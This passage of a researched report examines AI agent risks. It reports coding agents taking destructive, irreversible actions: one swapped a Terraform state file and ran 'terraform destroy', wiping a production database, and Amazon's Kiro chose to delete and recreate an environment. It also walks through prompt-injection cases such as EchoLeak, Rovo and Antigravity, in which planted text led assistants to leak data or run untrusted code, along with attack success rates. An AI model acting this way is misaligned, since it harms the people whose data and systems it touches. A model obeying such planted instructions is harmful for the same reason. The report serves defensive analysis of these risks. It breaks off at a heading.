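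Developers try to mark the difference by labeling the email as the result of a tool call and training the model to give less weight to instructions with that label. But the label is just more text in the sequence, and the training produces a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so unfamiliar wording can defeat it. Conventional software can separate commands from data more firmly. A program can send a database a command and a customer's name through different channels, and the database will store the name as a name even if it looks like a command.

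Users often want a model to follow instructions in a file, so telling it never to do so wouldn't solve the problem. A programmer may ask an agent to install a project by following the project's guide, and an office worker may ask an assistant to deal with the requests in their inbox. The model has to work out which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can make a harmful one look like part of the job.

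### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on behalf of outsiders long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

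Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who wanted output in a certain file would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, and ordinary users had none for the billing file. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too.

Restricting an agent's capabilities would help against many injections. An agent that can only read the inbox can't forward anything, even if an email contains instructions to do so. But restrictions help less when the job requires the same authority that the attacker wants to exploit. An assistant that answers customers has to be able to send email, and no permission setting can distinguish a reply the user wants from one that a stranger has induced the model to write.

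### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison lists three conditions that together make data theft possible: the model has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can influence, and it has some way to send information out. If any one is missing, an attacker can't steal data this way. An attacker who wants to destroy data only needs a model that reads their text and has permission to delete the data.

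Suppose a company has an assistant that answers employees' questions using a folder of salaries and contracts that only trusted staff can edit. The company then lets the assistant read its public enquiries mailbox, but not send from it. A stranger's email might now cause a wrong answer, but only the employee who asked would see it. Later, someone adds a web lookup tool so that the assistant can check suppliers' opening hours.

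| Connection | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way to send information out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary and contract folder | Yes | No | No |
| Public enquiries mailbox, read-only | Some | Yes | No |
| Web lookup | No | Yes | Yes |

The web tool can send information out even though it only reads public pages, because each page request goes to whoever runs the site and can contain data. Email, the salary folder and the web tool could not leak salaries alone, but when a model is connected to all three, a stranger's email could lead it to include someone's salary in a request.

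A manager who reviewed each connection separately might reasonably approve all three, so the company needs to review the whole set whenever it adds a connection. Restricting the web tool to a few trusted sites would remove most of the risk.

### What researchers have been able to reach

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files, met all three conditions. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that a single email could make Copilot send data to someone with no access to the company's systems. The flaw was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. Copilot gathers material relevant to a user's question and gives it to the model, so a planted email could take effect during ordinary use.

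According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could have taken anything Copilot had gathered. The attack also evaded a Microsoft classifier, a program meant to detect such planted instructions. Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025. It said that nobody had exploited the flaw outside research and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

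The patch fixed that flaw, but researchers have kept finding others in Microsoft's Copilot products. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) describes one that exposed login codes and company files. In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that this attack also tampered with Copilot's persistent memory, which could let planted text affect later conversations. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, together named ReLeak.

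A company may also wrongly think it has blocked every way for data to leave. Atlassian makes Jira, which tracks companies' tasks, and Confluence, which stores their internal documents. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrates an attack on Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, that delivered Jira tickets and Confluence documents to the attacker's logs. The attack bypassed the setting that lets an organisation control web search, so an administrator who had turned search off might have wrongly assumed that nothing could leave that way. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, Atlassian has fixed a separate Rovo flaw that an attacker could trigger with one crafted link.

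Coding agents can be riskier because many of them can run programs. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) reports experiments in which an agent asked to summarise a repository sometimes ran untrusted code without asking permission. The experiments harmed nobody, but such code can usually access whatever the user's account can, unless a sandbox confines it. Patching one attack would not remove the underlying difficulty, because a coding agent has to read other people's files and run code to be useful. A sandbox without stored passwords or network access would limit the damage.

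Willison also quotes PromptArmor's 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page presented as a technical guide led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser.

These demonstrations show what an attacker could have reached, but not how often criminals carry out such attacks. A lack of known victims is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because the owner of stolen data may not notice the theft. The thief copies the data and leaves the original in place, and the agent may still give its user a good summary of the inbox.

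### How often attacks succeed

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of concealment in a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

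Attacking an agent was easier in the competition than it usually is in practice, because participants could see the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text. But participants varied in skill, and a few had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert might succeed more often than the average.

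Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports newer results from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. Gray Swan tried 1,804 attacks that had worked well across models. Against Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest public model until November, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other companies' models, the lowest success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

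Those attacks were a fixed set, but Anthropic also reports tests of Fable 5.1 with attacks tailored more closely to the scenarios or to Claude models. For coding and computer use, an automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. The browser attacks came from tests on an older Claude model, with ten attempts per scenario.

| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with any success | Successful attempts with added safeguards | Scenarios with any success, with added safeguards |
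|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The added safeguards check incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second program also checked the agent's actions and could block them.

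A different safeguard seems to have let many of the coding attacks succeed. When a filter flags a cybersecurity request as dangerous, Anthropic's system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came through it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the attacks that triggered the filter may also have been the stronger ones, which would make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is.

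Results in one setting are a poor guide to results in another. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, but an attacker who had 200 attempts at an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 78.6% of the time when there were no safeguards. For Fable 5.1, coding was the weaker setting. The models and attackers were different, so a company can't assume that a good score in one product will hold in another.

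Models have improved quickly in some tests. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that, without safeguards, browser attacks had a success rate of 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. The zero in the browser test is also encouraging, but those attackers hadn't adapted to the safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers easily defeated defences that had previously held attacks to a 0% success rate.

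### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some targets resist almost every attack while others fail after a few. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Assuming independence overstates the danger, but attackers with 100 attempts still succeeded more often than not.

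The coding results for Fable 5.1 show the same thing. With safeguards in place, the earlier attacker succeeded in about 2% of attempts, but succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios, or 45%. The 2% is the better guide to the risk from a single planted email, but the 45% better reflects what an attacker can achieve by trying repeatedly.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both should lower real-world success rates. But attackers can often buy the same product and practise on their own copy, though not with the victim's files and settings. The victim's system may then receive only the attempt that works.

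An attacker can also spread attempts across many people. If an email has a 0.1% chance of fooling each agent, sending it to a thousand agents would succeed about once on average. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so most such emails might fail everywhere, while a rare one works in hundreds of inboxes before anyone notices.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If so, a company with very sensitive data has good reason to remove one of Willison's conditions rather than rely on attacks rarely succeeding. It could have one assistant read public enquiries without access to the salary folder, and another read the folder without email or web access. Employees would have to do some of the work themselves whenever a question needed both assistants.

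## Generated code and configuration: from suggestion to running system

A tool call can change something within seconds. Code usually takes longer because it passes through several stages before customers depend on it, and each stage can stop some kinds of mistakes. But once deployed, the code runs every time someone uses the system, long after the model's session has ended.

### One change, stage by stage

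Suppose a car rental company wants to let customers download their invoices, and an engineer asks a coding agent to add the feature. The agent writes code that takes an invoice number from the web address and sends back that invoice. The code doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the customer who asked, so anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's invoice.

The suggestion first appears on the engineer's screen, where she can read it, try it or discard it. If she keeps it, she or the agent saves it as a commit, a recorded set of changes in the project's history. A commit makes the change easy to trace and reverse, but doesn't show whether the code works. The engineer or the agent then opens a pull request to ask the project's maintainers to merge the change into the main version.

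A colleague or another model reviews the diff. This review is the best chance to catch the flaw, since the reviewer can ask who should be able to see an invoice. But the flaw is a missing line, and the diff shows only what the agent added or removed.

Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test that logs in as a customer and downloads that customer's own invoice will pass. If the agent wrote the tests too, they may well have the same gap as the code. The build then combines the code and the outside packages it uses into a program that can run. A build fails if the code breaks the rules of the programming language or a package is missing, but the invoice code has neither problem.

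Deployment puts the program on the live servers. Many companies first release a change to a small share of users and reverse it if they see crashes or delays. The invoice feature lets people read other customers' invoices, but it causes no crashes or delays, so this check misses the flaw.

Finally, other projects may reuse the code. If the company publishes its invoicing module as a free package, other developers can install it without reading the code or seeing the original review. The company can remove the feature from its own site in minutes, but everyone else has to update their own copy.

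### How much code models write

Models now write most new code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing the code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that OpenAI also reports 75% or more.

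These percentages depend on what a company counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models were writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true of a minority of teams, and that the company-wide average was closer to 50% of merged lines.

Lines of code are a poor measure of work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure is a better measure of how much code needs review. If engineers spent as much time reviewing as before, each line would get about an eighth as much review time.

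In September 2026, coding agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March.

Outside researchers find AI-generated code harder to count because many agents leave few traces. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data collected up to late 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account, the method most studies rely on, would have found 28,154. They also found that pull request counts and commit counts pick up almost entirely different agents, with OpenAI's Codex dominating pull requests and nearly absent from commits. Bodkin and colleagues found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests to AI projects by June 2026, a figure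 they treat as a minimum.

### Who reads the pull requests

Maintainers reject many of the changes that agents propose. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in popular repositories and found that maintainers had merged 61%. A pull request can be rejected without a reviewer finding a mistake in it. In earlier studies summarised by *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most rejections came from abandoned reviews, duplicates, and failing builds or tests, and most rejected pull requests had no comment on any line of code.

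Three recent studies measured how closely people review AI-written pull requests, and their findings seem to disagree. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of agents' pull requests from 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed public projects into early 2026. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI projects up to June 2026.

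| Measure | Source | AI pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review, in projects with both kinds | Duma and colleagues | 29% | 35% |
| A person took part in the review, in projects with both kinds | Calculated from Duma and colleagues | 30% | 31% |
| Merged with no human review, early 2026 | Agarwal and colleagues | Falling towards 14% | About 14% |
| Examined only by the developer responsible | Agarwal and colleagues | 40% | 22% |
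| Reviewed by someone other than the author | Bodkin and colleagues | Typically about 8 points lower | About 80% |
| Human comments per line, relative to early 2024 | Bodkin and colleagues | 36% | 46% |

Duma and colleagues found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, agents' were slightly more likely to be reviewed. The content of the comments differed more than the review rates. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Nearly two thirds of the 33,596 came from Codex, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so the figures mostly describe the use of one product in 2025.

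People have since become less willing to merge agents' work unread. Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 the share was approaching that for human-written pull requests. They warn that agents' pull requests get independent review either more or less often than humans' do, depending on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer. Either choice is defensible, since she didn't write the code but presumably wants it merged.

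The drop in comments is harder to dismiss, though it affects human-written code nearly as much. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output almost tripled. Together, the two changes suggest that reviewers write at least as many comments as before but spread them over far more code. Bodkin and colleagues also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

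Companies seem to react differently from public projects. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and more changes needed revision. The extra reviewing stopped some of the gain in coding speed from reaching the finished software. Companies may differ partly because they pay people to review, while many public projects rely on volunteers.

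Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to test whether anyone understands the code. Independent auditors would pick pieces of work and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI help. If those people could not explain a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No company has tried the method yet.

### Models as reviewers

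Another response is to have models review the code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt agents. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every goal of review faster than people. It would still have people review a few kinds of change, such as those whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. The invoice feature would be one of these if nobody had written down who may see an invoice.

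Measured results give that argument only modest support. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), automated tools did substantially worse than human reviewers and seldom raised design or maintenance problems. Anthropic tested its own automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website and found that it would have caught about a third. Those bugs had got past the company's existing checks, so the tool would have been a useful addition. But a test on known bugs doesn't measure how many false alarms the tool would raise.

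### Security flaws and invented packages

*AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the security company Veracode, which found that AI-generated code passed security checks only 55% of the time. The article's title mentions Google, but the 55% comes from Veracode's tests, not from Google's code. Since the figure is a 2025 baseline and doesn't measure current models, researchers would have to give the same tasks to models released at different times to show whether newer ones write safer code.

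Anthropic offers weaker evidence of improvement, because it reports staff opinion about general quality rather than a count of security flaws. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Equal quality may not be enough either, because if engineers merge eight times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, eight times as many flaws reach the later checks.

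When a model writes code, it often names outside packages to install, and sometimes a package it names doesn't exist. Installing it usually fails with an error. But an attacker can register the name first and put malicious code there, an attack known as slopsquatting. The installation then succeeds, so no missing-package error reveals the mistake, and the attacker's code can run.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a 2024 study with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026 he collected almost 200,000 answers to programming questions, and in November he checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. In the 2024 study, commercial models had averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. The best models have improved little, while the one open model Churilov tested,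 DeepSeek V3.2, has caught up with them. However, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found much higher rates in some small open models.

All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to be registering invented names so far. Within about six months, real packages appeared under 25 of the 2,282 names in the study. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who reserved a name to protect it. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

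These models answered from memory. An agent that looks up a package before installing it should invent fewer package names, though the lookup would also find an attacker's package. Users can also easily mislead models by accident. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user asked for help with a package that didn't exist, and 16 of 17 models treated it as real. One supplied an install command, a usage example and a security tip.

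### Why configuration is different

Models write configuration files as readily as code. Programs such as Terraform change a company's computing infrastructure to match these files. A few missing lines can cause such a program to delete a database, and one changed word can make a private file store public.

Developers can test ordinary code on a spare machine with made-up data, but a realistic test of configuration needs a second copy of the equipment, which costs money and will still differ from the original. Checking the file's format is cheaper, but it won't catch an instruction to delete the main database if that instruction is correctly formatted.

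The effect of configuration also depends on facts outside the text. Terraform keeps a state file, its record of the infrastructure it manages, and the same command does different things with different state files. Before acting, Terraform can print a plan of what it will create, change or destroy. Having someone read that plan is probably the best check available.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

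Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data skills to more than 100,000 learners. He wrote *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* under the name alexeyondata.

On the evening of Thursday, 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had added the site to the Terraform setup that ran the course platform, although Claude had advised keeping the two apart. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of what already existed and started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items, asked the agent about it and cancelled the job.

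By then Terraform had created some duplicates, and he asked the agent to delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. He didn't notice the agent unpack the folder and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. The agent then wrote that it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to him, so he didn't stop it. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers.

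With the earlier state file, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates. Grigorev needed to know which state file was in place to judge the command, and the command didn't show that. A plan would have listed the database, but by his account the command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform didn't wait for anyone to read a plan.

The deletion also removed the backups he could see. He paid for faster support, and AWS staff found a copy he could not see. About 24 hours after the deletion, he had the database back, including 1,943,200 rows of course answers. Without that copy, he would have permanently lost the records of older courses from a platform that held two and a half years of students' work.

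Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself, which will work as long as he keeps reading carefully. His other changes depend less on his attention. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program rebuilds the database from a backup and checks that the copy works.

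### Amazon's outages

The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools were involved in at least two outages at AWS. In mid-December 2025, engineers let one of them, Kiro, make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The 13-hour outage that followed affected a tool customers use to track their costs. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had the same broad permissions as human operators, with no mandatory review by a colleague. The Stack quoted a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

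Amazon published a rebuttal that GeekWire described as unusually pointed. Amazon said an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It also said that the December event affected one service in parts of mainland China and led to no customer inquiries, and that the second incident did not affect any customer-facing AWS service. Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

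The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the outage required both a person with too much permission and a tool that chose to delete something. Narrower permissions could have prevented the outage, as they could have prevented the incident at PocketOS.

The dispute over Amazon's shopping site is harder to settle. In March 2026 the site had four severe incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that an internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, says that someone later deleted the reference to AI from an internal document.

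Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that AI-written code had not caused it. An engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki", as quoted in Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. If so, the model's output affected the website through a person who trusted it.

A briefing note and a denial don't show how many of the incidents AI contributed to. Amazon's managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. When most engineers use such tools, many outages will follow AI-assisted changes that didn't cause them. Several engineers also told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle. Amazon said a bug in automation software caused AWS's more serious outage in October 2025,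 which lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat and Venmo.

Amazon's new rule that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes adds an experienced reader. It also gives those engineers more to read.

### Checks that don't need an attentive reader

Deletion protection works even if the user is tired or trusts the agent too much. AWS blocks the deletion of a protected database until someone removes the protection. An agent with enough permission could remove the protection itself, so it also matters which systems the agent can reach, as Grigorev points out in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

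Formal verification can cover every possible input to a program, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone chose. A programmer states a property, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area", in mathematical terms. A person or a model then writes a proof that the property holds, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

Formal verification suits language models because an invalid proof does no harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker will reject it and the model can try again. He would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review the code. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* adds that for some kinds of task, such as translating code, people can define once what counts as correct and have a computer check every result against that definition. The human work then stays the same however much code the models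 write.

The obstacle to formal verification used to be the amount of expert work it took. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that an earlier version of Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to manage it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger project with its partner Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

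This is the strongest evidence that checking can keep up with the amount of code models write. But comparing 123 libraries with one operating system exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 proof covered the system's whole specified behaviour, while many of the new proofs cover much less. One of Anthropic's examples is a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or wrong answers that don't involve a memory error.

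A proof of that kind would not have caught the invoice flaw, since an invoice can go to the wrong customer without any memory error. Someone would have had to specify that customers may read only their own invoices, and a person who thought of that would probably have noticed the missing check anyway. But once the rule is written, a computer can check it after every change, when a reviewer might have forgotten it. A proof about Terraform's code would not have saved Grigorev's database either, because Terraform correctly destroyed what its state file listed.

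When Claude fixed a bug before completing a proof, the proof applies to the corrected code. Anyone running an older copy of the library has the bug until they install the new version.

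## Vulnerability scanning with partners: from a model's finding to an installed patch

Models also search existing software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. A vulnerability that a model finds stays open until someone writes a fix and users install it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they used it to search their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the public couldn't use the model because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. In June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

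Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, since anyone can read and reuse their code. Outsiders can follow this work on a public dashboard, but they can't see what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026).

### From access to installation

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents a browser uses to check that it has reached a bank's real website. wolfSSL's developers have since fixed the flaw, but the fix doesn't protect a product that uses wolfSSL until the company that makes the product adds the new version. The product's owner may also have to install an update.

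| Step | Who acts | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repository access | The software's owner, unless the code is public | An outsider sees private code, or the scan leaves out a part that matters |
| Search | The model | A missed flaw stays in the software |
| Candidate finding | The model | A false alarm uses up an expert's time |
| Reproduction | A security firm, or the maintainer | A real flaw stays open because someone dismissed it |
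| Severity rating | The model, then the firm and the maintainer | A serious flaw waits behind trivial ones |
| Report to the maintainer | The firm or Anthropic | A leaked report tells an attacker where to look |
| Patch | The maintainer, sometimes starting from a model's draft | The flaw survives, or the patch breaks something else |
| Release | The maintainer | Early publication exposes everyone who hasn't updated |
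| Installation | Users, or whoever runs their systems | The machine stays vulnerable although a fix exists |

The model doesn't need permission to search a public project, but only the maintainers can accept a patch. A wrong finding therefore usually wastes people's time rather than damaging a system, unless the error ends up in the patch.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected vulnerability from the model that no one has checked yet. In the full process, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and rates its severity again. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers.

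The maintainers then repeat much of this work. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool that a lot of internet infrastructure uses. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, explains that a team of seven experienced maintainers assesses the reports, which can take from hours to several days. If a report has merit, they test it, agree on a severity with the reporter, and draft a patch, partly to check that they understand the flaw.

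A release takes further work. As Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the curl project brought its October release forward because of one serious flaw and kept the details secret until the fix was ready. The release eventually covered 24 vulnerabilities. Stenberg then made 55 patches to apply the fixes to three older versions.

### How far the findings had got by 22 May 2026

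Anthropic published its first detailed figures about six weeks after the launch. They cover its scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of every severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 26.9% of candidates |
| Of these, assessed by a firm or by Anthropic | 1,752 | 28.2% of those rated high or critical |
| Valid | 1,587 | 90.6% of those assessed |
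| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those assessed |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | About 530 | 48.4% of the number confirmed |
| Patched | 75 | 14.2% of those reported |

People checked 1,752 of the model's findings and judged all but 165 valid. The biggest drops between finding and patch came from delays. Nobody had yet assessed 72% of the findings that the model rated serious, and maintainers had not yet patched 86% of the serious flaws reported to them.

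Multiplying these rates together would be a mistake, because not every group is a subset of the one before. Some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for an outside check. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these unvetted reports, and the model had rated 175 of them high or critical. If those 175 are all among the 530, only about 355 of the reported flaws had come through the checked route, about a third of the number confirmed. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported.

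The 14.2% is also an early figure. Anthropic's policy was normally to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time remained. Anthropic thought it was probably missing some patches as well, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this early average presumably leaves out the slow cases.

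### The count in November

More recent figures are available for flaws of every severity. The May column combines figures from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) with those quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The November column comes from Anthropic's dashboard.

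| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed valid by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported and not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a patch doubled while the backlog almost tripled. Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received roughly 150 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws a week. Some of the backlog is not dangerous, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check and some of those will be false alarms. Maintainers had responded to 71% of all reports.

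*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives a much lower number of fixes. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. That was only 15 more than in September. Cornelißen explains that these 217 are part of the dashboard's 629, which includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gives the dashboard's September count as 421, so by that measure maintainers had patched 208 more flaws by November. The dashboard is probably the better guide to patches, though its data still come from Anthropic.

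The number of duplicates on the ledger jumped from two to over 1,600. Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, but VulnCheck also took the jump as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The duplicates made extra work for maintainers, because many had already gone out as reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. By November the count of direct reports was down to 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

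In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and criticised the company for withholding details. The ledger partly meets his objection to taking so much on trust. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the description is published, anyone can check that it matches. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is real.

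### What maintainers receive

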